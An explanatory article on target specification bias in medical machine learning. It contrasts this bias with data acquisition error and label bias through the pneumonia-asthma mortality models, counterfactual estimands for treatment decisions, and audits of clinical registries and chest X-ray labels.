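# Target specification bias in supervised machine learning, and how it differs from data acquisition error and label bias

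## What a model predicts and what a clinician wants to know

Target specification bias is a mismatch between the quantity that people want a model to predict and the quantity that its training data record. It can exist even when every record is correct. The philosopher Eran Tal (2023) introduced the term in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* to describe this mismatch in software that supports medical decisions. Such software usually learns from hospital records how past patients fared under the care they received, but a doctor choosing a treatment wants to know how the current patient would fare under that treatment. Tal distinguishes the mismatch from two more familiar faults in medical data, data acquisition error and label bias, because correcting them does not remove it.

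### The pneumonia models

Tal's main example dates from the mid-1990s, when researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to lower the cost of treating pneumonia. They hoped a computer model could help doctors distinguish the many patients who could recover safely at home on antibiotics from those who needed a hospital bed. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 hospitals in 23 US states. About 11% of these patients died in hospital.

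The researchers used supervised learning. A program receives past cases, each with a set of features and a label, and fits a formula that predicts the label from the features. Here the features were 46 facts from around the time of admission, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The label was whether the patient died. The researchers fitted their models to 9,847 cases, the training set, and kept the other 4,352 as a test set to check the predictions on patients not used in the fitting.

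A common score for such a model is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which revisits the project two decades later, reports an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network, the most accurate model of the 1990s, and 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Tal cites the 0.86 as a score for predicting deaths, but both figures come from a second, smaller dataset of 2,287 patients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used that dataset to predict whether a patient would die, have a severe complication or be admitted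 to intensive care. Among the 14,199 inpatients, logistic regression scored 0.843 and the network about 0.02 higher, so 0.86 is roughly right for deaths too, but the network's lead was much smaller.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how another program in the project produced if-then rules that a doctor could read. According to Caruana and colleagues, one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The rule looked absurd because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but it was true of the data. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the 14,199 cases, asthma was again associated with a lower risk of dying, as were chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

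The project's doctors said that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than pneumonia patients in general because they usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked very well. The 2015 paper states this explanation as fact. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) is more cautious. In that account, the doctors said this was "probably" what had happened, and that people with asthma probably also notice trouble with their breathing sooner and seek help faster. Neither account gives any data on the care that the patients with asthma received. The explanation is a sensible inference from clinical experience, but nobody in the project seems to have tested it.

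A rival explanation is that the heightened immune responses of people with asthma help them to clear infections, as Zein and colleagues (2017) propose in *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality*. Their data, which Medical Xpress' *Protective association identified for asthma against sepsis* (2017) summarises, came from patients in hospital with pneumonia and other infections. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that, among people with severe sepsis in intensive care, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of those without asthma. Because all of these patients were in intensive care, admission to it cannot explain the difference. These are raw rates for a different illness, and the asthmatic patients may have arrived earlier or been younger. Still, if asthma itself gives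 some protection, part of the low risk in the pneumonia data would have remained without the special treatment, and the model's error was smaller than the usual account implies.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. The rules had picked up the asthma pattern, so the network surely had too, and nobody could inspect it for other patterns of the same kind. They went ahead with logistic regression, where a person could find the weight on asthma and change it. Tal disagrees with the view, often drawn from this episode, that the problem lies in opaque models. The logistic regression supports him because it had the same error as the network, though its readability made the error easier to notice.

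### Outcomes that did not happen

Let X be a patient's features and Y the outcome, with 1 for death and 0 for survival. Supervised learning estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome among patients with features X, which here is the share of them who died. For a treatment such as intensive care, let Y(1) be the outcome a patient would have with it and Y(0) the outcome the same patient would have without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and only one of them happens to any given patient.

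A doctor who wonders whether a patient can safely do without intensive care wants E[Y(0) | X]. The labels are a mixture: Y(1) for the patients who received the treatment and Y(0) for the rest. Subtracting one average from the other gives

E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y | X] = P(treated | X) × E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X, treated]

The gap is the share of such patients who received the treatment, multiplied by the average amount by which it reduced their risk. It is zero if nobody received the treatment or if the treatment had no effect. Good care can therefore make the labels misleading, because the gap is largest where doctors treated most of the patients who needed help and treated them well.

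Some invented figures show how this can turn a ranking upside down.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Share who receive intensive care | 80% | 10% |
| Their risk of death with that care | 5% | 10% |
| Their risk of death had they gone without it | 25% | 20% |
| Risk of death among the patients who do go without it | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths in the records, E[Y \| X] | 6% | 10% |
| Deaths if nobody received it, E[Y(0) \| X] | 22% | 11% |

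A model that fits these records perfectly predicts a 6% risk for the asthmatic patients and a 10% risk for the others. Without intensive care, the asthmatic patients would have twice the risk of the others. A doctor who reads the model's output as the risk without intensive care will reserve beds for the wrong patients.

The real data were less suited than the invented data to the choice between home and hospital, because all 14,199 patients were inpatients. If "treatment" means a hospital bed, every patient received it, and the data contain no cases of Y(0). Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that any model from this database had in reality learned to predict the risk of death among inpatients. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption that would make such a model useful for admissions: a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability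 of death at home. Sending patients home or to hospital at random would have shown whether this was true, but they judged that such a trial would be unethical because some very ill people would have gone home.

The second dataset included patients who stayed at home, which helped only in part. Of 686 test patients, the neural network recommended home treatment for 394, five of whom (1.3%) had a bad outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital. Other counts in the 2005 paper imply that two of the five bad outcomes were among the 262 patients at home and three were among the 132 in hospital. Cooper and colleagues state in a footnote that no one knows how those 132 would have done at home, and they assume the patients' outcomes would have been the same. Their estimate that the model could save the United States $1.48 billion a year depends on this and other assumptions.

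They do defend the assumption. They set the threshold so that the network recommended home treatment only for patients at very low risk, and they cite a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors who could see a mortality model's output used fewer hospital resources without harm to patients' well-being. So the assumption may hold well enough for most patients a model rates as low-risk. It fails for patients whose risk is low because of the treatment, and a doctor cannot identify them from the predicted risk alone.

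### From the target variable to the record

Tal shows where this gap fits among the problems a label can have. He borrows his framework from metrology, the science of measurement, where nobody expects even an atomic clock to match the definition of the second exactly. The key idea is operationalization, which means replacing a variable that can't be observed directly with an observable stand-in. Supervised learning uses a series of stand-ins, each standing in for the one before it.

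The target variable, at the top, is the quantity that decision makers want predicted, as they define it. For the pneumonia model, Tal takes this to be the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care. Hospitals cannot record that risk, because patients have never all received the same quality of care. The intended label, one step down, is the label a case would have if someone collected data about the actual world without error. For the pneumonia model, it is whether the patient in fact died. The actual label, below that, is the one in the dataset, and it depends on some test, verdict or coding rule. The recorded data, at the bottom, are the entries as people made and stored them. Each step down can introduce an error, and Tal names the errors by where they arise.

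| Error | Where it enters | What it would look like in the pneumonia data |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition error (also called measurement error) | In recording or storing the data | A clerk enters a patient who died as discharged |
| Label bias | Between the intended label and the actual label | The researchers want all deaths within 60 days, but the label covers only deaths in hospital |
| Target specification bias | Between the target variable and the intended label | A patient survives thanks to intensive care, and the doctor wants to know the risk without it |

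The label-bias entry is close to what the project did. The 1997 study recorded patients as alive if they left the hospital alive, whatever happened afterwards. That label is correct if the researchers meant to predict deaths in hospital, but if they meant deaths from pneumonia anywhere, it is wrong for a patient who went home and died of pneumonia a week later. An auditor therefore cannot check for label bias until someone has written down what the label was meant to record.

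The asthma error arises earlier, in the choice of what to predict. Tal sees no reason to think that anyone significantly miscounted the deaths, and the patients marked as survivors did survive. But the labels recorded outcomes under the care patients actually received, while the physicians wanted to know about death under equal care. "Equal care" is itself a loose description. A doctor deciding on admission needs to compare the risk at home with the risk in hospital, which makes two target variables, and Tal accepts that one decision may call for several such predictions. There is more than one reasonable choice of which treatment the zero in Y(0) stands for.

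The same problem arises in diagnosis. Suppose a program screens skin lesions for cancer, with biopsy results as labels. Doctors in the United States typically diagnose Black patients at a later stage, so the data may contain few early-stage samples from Black patients. The referring doctor wants to know what a timely and accurate examination would find, but the labels reflect the examinations that people actually had. This example is harder to classify in Tal's scheme than the pneumonia one, since he also lists unrepresentative samples as a source of label bias. The classification depends on which population the labels are meant to represent. The missing cases are label bias if that population is everyone with the disease, but if it is only the patients examined under current practice, the labels are unbiased and the problem is target specification bias.

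Tal argues that even an ideal dataset contains only stand-ins for what its users want to know, and that whether a stand-in is good enough depends on how they define the target. One might object that machine learning was never meant to predict what would have happened under different circumstances, and that a model only needs to match reliable labels on new patients. Tal answers that this confuses intended labels with target variables. This seems right about decision tools, though it does not make every mismatch a fault of the model. Caruana made much the same point in 2017. An insurer setting prices wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die under the care they normally get, so the model's low figure is correct for that purpose. Using the same figure to decide who gets a hospital bed is dangerous.

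Tal also distinguishes target specification bias from the narrower proxy bias, in which the label is a different kind of thing from the target, as when the cost of care stands in for illness. In the pneumonia case, the label and the target were both deaths. No better label was available, because the deaths that would have occurred under other care are not in any record.

### What better data does to the gap

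Cleaning the data therefore does not remove the bias. In his summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Tal writes that the bias tends to become more pronounced as data quality improves, because the effects behind it are real. Asthmatic patients did die less often, so a more accurate dataset shows this more clearly.

In the invented example, suppose clerks record the wrong outcome, at random, for one patient in ten. The recorded death rate among asthmatic patients is then 14.8% instead of 6%, and a model trained on those records will predict about 14.8%. Correcting the records lowers the prediction to 6%, which is further from the 22% that the doctor wants to know. For patients without asthma, the same correction moves the prediction from 18% to 10%, which is closer to the target of 11%. So "tends to" is the right strength for the claim, which Tal supports with an argument,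 not a measurement. Cleaning the records brings the model's predictions closer to E[Y | X], the wrong quantity, but doesn't change the difference between E[Y | X] and E[Y(0) | X].

More data of the same kind will not reveal the problem either. If a hospital keeps sending asthmatic patients to intensive care, next year's records will show the same pattern as this year's, and so will any test set drawn from them. Raising the predicted risk for asthmatic patients to its proper level will lower the model's score on such a test set, because the score measures only how well predictions match labels. Tal calls this the label-matching conception of accuracy and argues that it overstates how accurate a tool is for the people who use it. Correcting the predicted risk makes the model more accurate with respect to the target variable and also makes the allocation of beds fairer. Tal uses the case to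 question the common view that a model must give up accuracy to gain fairness.

Tal named the problem, but others had described parts of it earlier. Potential outcomes go back to Jerzy Neyman's statistical work on field experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them in 1974 to data from outside experiments. The pneumonia researchers had described a version of the problem by 1995. In 2020 Jessica Paulus and David Kent, whom Tal quotes, called observed mortality "an imperfect proxy for mortality under ideal care". Tal separates the problem from data acquisition error and label bias, and requires a tool's developers and users to state what should "remain equal" in the imagined comparison, then test their beliefs about how the actual world differs from it. They cannot settle that choice by statistical methods. In Tal's example, a program could perhaps estimate what diagnosis a child with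 asthma would have received as an adult, but the tests and treatments for children and adults are so different that no doctor could use the answer.

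## Writing down the target variable

The people who will use a tool have to write down its target, ideally before anyone fits a model. "Risk of death from pneumonia" is too vague a target for building or auditing a model, because it doesn't specify which patients, what period or what care. Statisticians call the full description an estimand, the exact quantity an analyst wants to estimate.

### What the description contains

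*Risk-based decision making* (Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2023) works through a decision about childbirth in a high-risk pregnancy. The table shows this example beside an invented description for the pneumonia decision.

| Part of the target | Childbirth | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Vaginal delivery or caesarean section | Treatment at home or in hospital |
| Patients | Women at least 36 weeks pregnant, with an illness or complication, in hospital to give birth | Adults who arrive at an emergency department with pneumonia |
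| Moment of prediction | Start of labour | When the first blood tests come back |
| Outcome | Death of mother or baby, or intensive care for either | Death from any cause |
| Time horizon | 72 hours | 30 days |
| Care assumed to follow | Vaginal delivery, with a caesarean later if staff would usually perform one | Antibiotics at home, with admission if the patient gets worse |
| Features | Seven facts known at the start of labour, such as the baby's heart rate | Facts known at that moment, such as age and asthma |

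Each target covers one option, so a second target is needed for the other: an immediate caesarean, or a hospital bed.

It is easy to build a model on the wrong patients for the decision it is meant to inform. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for people on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. That decision concerns patients who are not on ECMO and may never be.

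The hardest part to write is the care that follows the initial choice of treatment. "Vaginal delivery" could mean delivering vaginally whatever happens, or starting that way and letting staff switch to a caesarean as they usually would. It could also mean following a rule, such as performing a caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate stays below 110 beats per minute for three minutes or rises above 160. Luijken and colleagues write a separate estimand for each of these meanings.

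The usual-care version is closest to the choice a woman in labour has, since doctors can still switch to a caesarean if the baby is in distress. But it ties the prediction to how doctors practised in the hospitals in the data. In a hospital where doctors switch to a caesarean much sooner, the predicted risk may be wrong. A fixed plan or an explicit rule avoids this dependence, but the prediction then applies only to people who would follow that plan or rule.

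Staff may also decide more than once. If they consult the model every hour, the target becomes the risk for women still in labour, given everything recorded so far. The target may only need to specify the care for the next hour, because staff will then decide again.

### Four ways to treat later treatment

Patients often start a treatment between the prediction and the outcome, which epidemiologists call treatment drop-in. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) describe four estimands that handle drop-in differently, adapted from ICH E9(R1), an international guideline on clinical trials. The guideline's fifth estimand concerns patients who would never start such a treatment, but van Geloven and colleagues found no obvious counterpart for it in prediction.

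Let T be the time from prediction to the event, V the time from prediction to the start of treatment, h the time horizon, and X the patient's features at prediction.

**Ignore treatment:** P(T ≤ h | X)

This is the risk of the event whether or not the patient starts treatment before it. British doctors use a model of this kind, QRISK3, to help decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. It predicts the risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Its developers used data on people who were not taking statins at the start and ignored any they took later. This kind of risk is suitable for telling patients what will probably happen to them if doctors keep treating people as they do now.

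**Composite:** P(min(T, V) ≤ h | X)

A composite target variable also counts the start of treatment as an event. Heart researchers, for example, often predict a composite of death from heart disease, heart attack, and procedures to open or bypass blocked arteries. This makes sense if the procedure almost certainly prevented a heart attack, or if needing treatment is itself a sign of serious illness. One minus the composite risk is the chance of staying free of both the event and the treatment.

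**While untreated:** P(T ≤ h and T < V | X)

This is the chance that the event happens before treatment starts, such as the risk of dying on the waiting list for a liver. It is useful where treatment is scarce and patients have to wait for it.

**Hypothetical:** P(T(never) ≤ h | X)

The hypothetical risk uses T(never), the time at which the event would happen if the patient never received the treatment. For example, a couple considering IVF might want to know their chance of pregnancy without it. In the notation of the pneumonia example, the hypothetical risk is E[Y(0) | X], while the ignore-treatment risk is E[Y | X]. Complete records are enough to estimate the other three risks for patients who are treated as past patients were, but estimating the hypothetical risk also requires causal assumptions that nobody can fully test.

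### One group of dialysis patients, four answers

Van Geloven and colleagues estimated all four for 2,045 Dutch patients with kidney failure who started dialysis. The event was death and the treatment was a kidney transplant. During the study 749 patients received a transplant and 1,470 died, 248 of them after a transplant. The models used only age and type of dialysis as features. The table gives the ten-year results for a 50-year-old who starts on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood.

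| Estimand | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | What is the risk of dying if nobody receives a transplant? | 59–62% |
| Ignore treatment | What is the risk of dying if transplants remain as available as in recent years? | 43% |
| While untreated | What is the risk of dying before receiving a transplant? | 34% |
| Composite | What is the chance of either dying or receiving a transplant? | 95% |

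A patient would probably find the composite easier to understand as a 5% chance of being alive after ten years without having had a transplant. The figures also imply that about 61% of such patients receive a transplant within ten years (95 − 34) and that about 9% die after one (43 − 34). These percentages are rough because the estimates come from separately fitted models.

The composite risk was nearly the same at age 70 as at age 50. Older patients are more likely to die and younger ones are more likely to receive a transplant, so the same composite risk can reflect very different chances of each outcome. The gap between the hypothetical and ignore-treatment risks was wider at 50 because more patients that age receive transplants.

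The range of 59–62% comes from four estimation methods and understates the uncertainty. The most thorough method adjusted for other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium, but doctors consider much more than that when choosing transplant patients. If they tend to choose healthier people, the patients who never received a transplant were sicker than average, and the true figure may be below 59%. The team offers the model as an illustration, not for clinical use.

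Still, the choice of estimand matters a great deal here, and published models often leave it unclear. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review that found 16 models of time to death on dialysis. In five, follow-up stopped at transplant, which implies the hypothetical risk, but no explanation was given. Three counted deaths after transplant, three excluded patients who received a transplant, and for the other five the approach was not reported. A doctor who compares two of these models could unknowingly be comparing a figure like 43% with one like 60%.

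### Deciding whether to treat

Van Geloven and colleagues hold that only the hypothetical risk can inform a decision to start the treatment. Predictions of the other three risks are valid only if doctors go on treating patients as they did in the data. If doctors use such a prediction to treat patients differently, it is no longer valid, a problem known as the prediction paradox.

With QRISK3, a person may appear to be at low risk partly because similar people started statins a few years later. If a doctor sees the low figure and decides against statins, part of the reason it was low no longer applies. The while-untreated risk can mislead even more. If doctors treat the most urgent patients within days, those patients have little time to die untreated, so their risk will look small. The composite risk can be high simply because doctors often treat such patients.

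A high risk under current care is not a much better guide, even though it may seem to call for more aggressive treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that "current care" is often so poorly defined that nobody can say what would be more aggressive. The prediction also does not show whether more treatment would help.

Untreated risk alone does not show how much a patient would benefit from treatment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts giving help to the people at highest baseline risk with giving it to those it would help most. Suppose one patient's risk of death is 40% without a treatment and 38% with it, and another's is 20% without it and 5% with it. A doctor with one dose who looks only at untreated risk will give it to the first patient, although the second would benefit far more. Untreated risk is necessary for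 this kind of decision but usually not sufficient, so the target should also include the risk with treatment, E[Y(1) | X].

The liver-transplant example in *Prediction Under Interventions* includes both. The outcome is death or removal from the waiting list because of worsening health, within three years. The aim is to estimate the risk of this outcome for everyone on the list at a given time, first if they receive a transplant now and then if they never receive one. When a donor liver arrives, the people allocating it could compare the two risks for each candidate.

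Some statisticians object to all hypothetical estimands because they would rather "stick to this world" than rely on assumptions that no data can test. Van Geloven and colleagues reply in the 2020 paper that a model's future use should determine the estimand, and that analysts can check how much the answer changes under different assumptions. This seems right, because a good estimate of a different quantity can still lead to the wrong treatment.

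A better objection is that "never" is unrealistic, because few people would go ten years without any possibility of a transplant. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) raises a similar objection to clinical trial analyses that stop counting patients when they stop taking a drug. Such analyses in effect estimate what would happen if people took the drug continuously, whatever the side effects and even if it did not work.

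The usual-care estimand from the childbirth example deals with much of this. It fixes the choice the patient faces now and lets later care vary. That makes it partly hypothetical, which suggests the rule in the 2020 paper is slightly too strict. A target has to fix the treatment decision being made now, but it can allow that treatment later.

The choice of estimand does not always change a model's results much. In *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) studied 710 men with prostate cancer in Turin, 302 of whom had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis. They built two models to predict whether the cancer would spread within five years, one that ignored the surgery and one fitted to simulated patients who never had it. Switching models moved only 11.6% of the men into a different risk band,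 and on the simulated patients the AUC was 0.83 for the first model and 0.84 for the second.

This is weak evidence that the distinction is unimportant, even for prostate cancer. The cancer spread in only 48 men, so the estimated effect of surgery on spread was very uncertain. The men who had surgery were also much less likely to die of other causes, probably because surgeons had chosen healthier men. As a result, in the simulation without surgery, more men died of something else before their cancer could spread. This kept the predicted risk of spread down and may partly explain why the two models agree.

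### Choosing what to hold equal

For diagnosis, Tal defines the target as the diagnosis the patient would receive if everyone with the same symptoms had a timely and accurate test. Recorded diagnoses differ from this because doctors order different tests depending on a patient's age, sex and known risks, and the same test may be less accurate for some groups. Some patients also refuse tests or have no access to them.

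"Timely" and "accurate" still need definitions. A usable version of the target might specify a biopsy done within two weeks of the first visit and read by a specialist. Without such details, two developers could build models for different targets and both believe they had followed Tal's definition.

Tal assumes that a patient's features affect the care they receive, and that both the features and the care affect the outcome. In the imagined scenario, patients still differ in their features, but those differences no longer affect their care.

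A target variable can hold too much equal across patients, as in Tal's example of predicting what diagnosis children with asthma would receive if they were adults. A sensible target would hold equal how promptly and how well doctors examine the children, but keep age as a feature. One test, though Tal does not put it this way, is whether someone could offer the imagined care to this patient. By that test, a modeller could define the target as if a clinic examined the child sooner, but not as if the child were an adult.

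Equal care is often better defined as applying the same rule to every patient than as giving every patient the same treatment. For pneumonia, the rule could be "the recommended antibiotic that this patient can tolerate, within four hours". Giving every patient the same antibiotic would be equal, but of no use to those who are allergic to it.

Even "no treatment" can be hard to define. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, note that a doctor who prescribes a statin may also recommend exercise, a better diet and giving up smoking. The target definition has to specify whether an untreated patient still receives that advice. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* says that "transplant" covers several treatments, because donor livers vary in quality, but that "never treated" has only one version. That is reasonable if "untreated"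 just means "without a new liver". It is less convincing where the alternative is a mixture of advice and other drugs, or where hospitals differ in how well they look after people on the waiting list.

Van Geloven and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each treatment whether the target variable should fix its use or leave it as part of usual care. A model for statin decisions, for example, would fix statin use but leave blood-pressure drugs as part of usual care, provided doctors keep prescribing them in much the same way. This condition matters when a model is moved to another hospital or country. Sperrin and colleagues describe a model that predicts death from heart failure, built where patients with severe disease are likely to receive a heart transplant. It will perform poorly where few hearts are available, unless the target variable's definition includes their availability.

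### When people want different targets

Tal warns that patients, physicians, administrators, insurers and policymakers may specify the same target in conflicting ways, and recommends consulting all of them about what the tool should predict. In the dialysis example, a 50-year-old planning the next decade will probably care most about the 43%, which includes the chance of a transplant. Someone running the waiting list may want the 34%. A health ministry planning dialysis services may want the composite, since it shows how long people are likely to stay alive without a transplant. A doctor judging what a transplant could prevent needs the 59–62%.

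A developer can report all four figures, each clearly labeled, so these differences conflict only when a single score has to settle a decision. If a hospital ranks pneumonia patients for beds by one risk score, the administrator's forecast under normal care and the doctor's estimate without intensive care can put the asthmatic patients at opposite ends of the list. Tal does not explain how to settle such a dispute. Consultation will at least reveal it, but someone still has to decide whose target variable the score should predict.

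The choice of outcome can also hide disagreement about how to weigh different harms. In the childbirth example, a single outcome combines harm to the mother with harm to the baby. A caesarean may protect a baby in distress while exposing the mother to blood loss and infection, and two women with the same risks may reasonably choose differently. Luijken and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the mother's and baby's risks separately might be more helpful. They also prefer to show the risk under each option rather than have a program recommend one, because patients and professionals may weigh the outcomes differently and may change their minds.

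### When the actual outcome is the right target

Some medical predictions don't need an imagined scenario. Sperrin and colleagues distinguish decisions people make to change a risk from decisions they make because of it. A dying patient's family, for example, may want to know how long the patient is likely to live so they can prepare. The ordinary prediction, under the care the patient will actually receive, suits this purpose, but it would be unsuitable for a doctor deciding whether to continue treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues give psychological support and care planning as further examples of uses that suit the ordinary prediction.

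Forecasting demand for beds is perhaps the clearest case. King, Farrington and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*, built a tool for University College London Hospitals. The bed planners specified the target themselves, asking to know at four set times each day how many emergency patients would need beds in the next four and eight hours. The tool estimates each current patient's probability of admission, combines these probabilities and adds an estimate for patients yet to arrive. For the eight hours after 4 p.m., its forecasts were wrong by 4.0 admissions on average, compared with 6.5 for the conventional method, a rolling six-week average.

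The planners want to know how many people doctors will actually admit. If doctors admit asthmatic patients more readily than others, the forecast should reflect that, because even an unnecessary admission fills a bed. The intended label and the target variable are the same, so there is no target specification bias. The forecast can still be inaccurate for other reasons, such as errors in the records or a change in admission practice.

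A small change in a model's purpose can bring the bias back. Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, used 38,656 planned operations to forecast how many patients would go to intensive care after surgery. Their labels were actual admissions, which suit a manager deciding how many nurses to call in tomorrow, but not someone deciding how many beds the hospital ought to have. When intensive care is full, hospitals look after some high-risk patients on general wards or cancel their operations, so past admissions partly reflect the number of beds there were. Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues also suggest that the model could flag patients who have no booked bed, so that a doctor can review them. For that use, the target is closer to who would benefit from intensive care than to who would have received it in the past.

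Planners may also choose a counterfactual target on purpose. According to UCL CORU's *4a. Specify requirements for emergency demand prediction*, later forecasts for the same London hospital are "aspirational" and assume that the emergency department meets its four-hour waiting-time targets. If patients wait longer, fewer of them may reach a ward within the eight hours than the forecast predicted, even if the forecast was right about the demand the planners wanted to estimate.

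## Checking labels for data acquisition error and label bias

Once a team has written down its target variable and the label that will stand in for it, the team can check whether the labels in its dataset are correct. Someone may have recorded a result incorrectly, which is data acquisition error, or the result itself may have been wrong, which is label bias. The two need different checks, because comparing the dataset with patients' charts exposes recording mistakes but usually misses a wrong test result that someone recorded correctly.

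### Errors in the record

Tal counts incorrect entries, missing data, noise and duplicate records as data acquisition errors. A missing value can do a lot of harm if software treats it as "no", because a patient whose test result never arrived is then recorded as testing negative. A duplicate record counts one patient twice. If one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test will also overstate how well the model performs on new patients, because the model was trained on some of the patients in the test set. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for methods that clean collections of skin photographs, also counts two pictures of the same lesion from different angles as duplicates.

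Coding mistakes are harder to classify. Hospitals turn diagnoses into standard codes, largely for billing, and a clerk who picks the wrong code makes a data acquisition error. But *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* warns that hospitals choose codes to maximise payment, that coding practice changes over time, and that patients with the same disease may get different codes. A code can therefore follow the billing rules and still be a poor label for the disease, which is label bias in Tal's terms.

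Software can find some recording errors by itself. *Design and evaluation of an automated pediatric acute lymphoblastic leukemia registry* describes checks for missing values, duplicate identifiers, values outside the possible range and events in an impossible order. At one hospital, 408,036 of 12.8 million entries (3.2%) failed the check for missing values, and none did after repairs. Another check flagged patients prescribed leucovorin, a drug that limits the side effects of the cancer drug methotrexate, but with no record of methotrexate within seven days. The team did not change those records because they might have a clinical explanation.

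Such checks can't find an entry that is wrong but plausible, such as an age of 46 typed as 64. Finding these errors requires an audit of the dataset against its sources. The auditor draws a random sample of patients, compares each value in the dataset with the original chart and notes the likely cause of any difference. The sample has to be big enough to be informative. *Validating the Data Completeness and Accuracy of the Canadian Cystic Fibrosis Registry* calculated that 160 charts were needed to show that the error rate was below its limit of 10%, and made sure that the sample included patients with two important complications, diabetes and liver disease.

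*Validation of a nationwide clinical quality registry* (van de Sanden, Nielen and colleagues, 2026) audited the Dutch registry of surgery for stomach and oesophageal cancer. An independent physician checked 27 items for each of 180 patients, 30 from each of six hospitals. Of the 4,860 values, 75 (1.5%) differed from the chart or were missing without good reason. The rate varied widely between items.

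| Item | Patients with an error | Share of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness for anaesthesia (ASA score) | 17 | 9.4% |
| Whether the surgeon removed the whole tumour | 12 | 6.7% |
| Days in intensive or medium care | 10 | 5.6% |
| Readmission to intensive or medium care | 5 | 2.8% |
| Complications | 2 | 1.1% |
| Death | 0 | 0% |

About 27% of the errors were wrong entries, 21% were values that were in the chart but that staff had not entered, and 19% came from misunderstanding the registry's definitions. All 12 errors about tumour removal were missing values. The pathologist had reported that the edges of the removed tissue were free of cancer, but staff had sometimes filled in the registry before that report arrived, which may explain the missing values. Most errors about intensive care came from misunderstanding the definitions. For example, some staff counted the days of a patient's first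 stay but not those after readmission.

The average of 1.5% is therefore a poor guide to the quality of any particular label. A model trained on this registry to predict death would have very accurate labels, but one trained to predict days in intensive care would have a wrong label for about one patient in 18.

Even the zero for deaths is weaker evidence than it looks. If 5% of the 180 patients died, that would be nine people, and finding all nine deaths in the registry is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a registry that misses up to 28% of deaths. An auditor who needs to know how often a dataset misses a rare outcome should start from a separate list of people who had it, such as a death register. Such a list would also help find patients whom nobody entered in the dataset, which this kind of audit can't do.

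The Dutch team also tried a less laborious method, comparing the registry with insurance claims for 639 patients. The two sources differed on 8.0% of values, but when hospitals investigated 75 of the differences, only 31 (41%) were errors in the registry. For readmission to intensive care, the method flagged 41% of patients, and only two of the 11 flags that hospitals checked were real errors. The claims also covered just 10 of the 40 items the team wanted to check. Reading the charts took about seven minutes per patient, so one person could check a test set of 1,000 patients in roughly three working weeks, which seems a modest amount of work for a tool that will influence treatment.

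An error rate of this size is not unusual for a well-run registry. *The impact of data quality monitoring of a multicenter prospective registry*, an audit of records on pacemakers and similar devices, found 125 errors in 13,800 values, or 0.9%.

### Chest X-rays labelled by software

Error rates can be far higher when a program assigns the labels. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two public collections that together contain about 600,000 chest X-rays, get their labels from a program that searches radiologists' written reports for mentions of disease. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists reviewed 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. Each radiologist agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels. For pneumonia, agreement ranged from 15% to 45%.

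Rafferty and Rajan then checked the original reports. For 64 of the 70 CheXpert images where at least one radiologist rejected the label, the report supported the radiologist's view. In one example from MIMIC-CXR, the program labelled the image as pneumonia even though the report recorded no sign of it. Programs of this kind often mishandle negation and phrases such as "cannot exclude".

If the original radiologist's verdict is the actual label, most of these are data acquisition errors, because the software recorded the verdict wrongly. One could instead treat the software as part of the labelling procedure and call the result label bias. Either way, a team can correct these labels by rereading the reports, without re-examining the X-rays. A more lasting remedy is to avoid free text. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* takes its labels from structured reports, in which radiologists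 grade a fixed list of findings.

The sample contained equal numbers of common and rare labels, so the 49–59% does not estimate the share of correct labels across the collections. Some of the published counts don't add up exactly. Still, errors are so frequent that a model's score against these labels is a poor measure of how well it detects pneumonia.

Rereading reports would not settle every case. The two radiologists disagreed with each other about the label on 20% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 19% of the CheXpert images. Usually one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the disease.

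### When experts disagree

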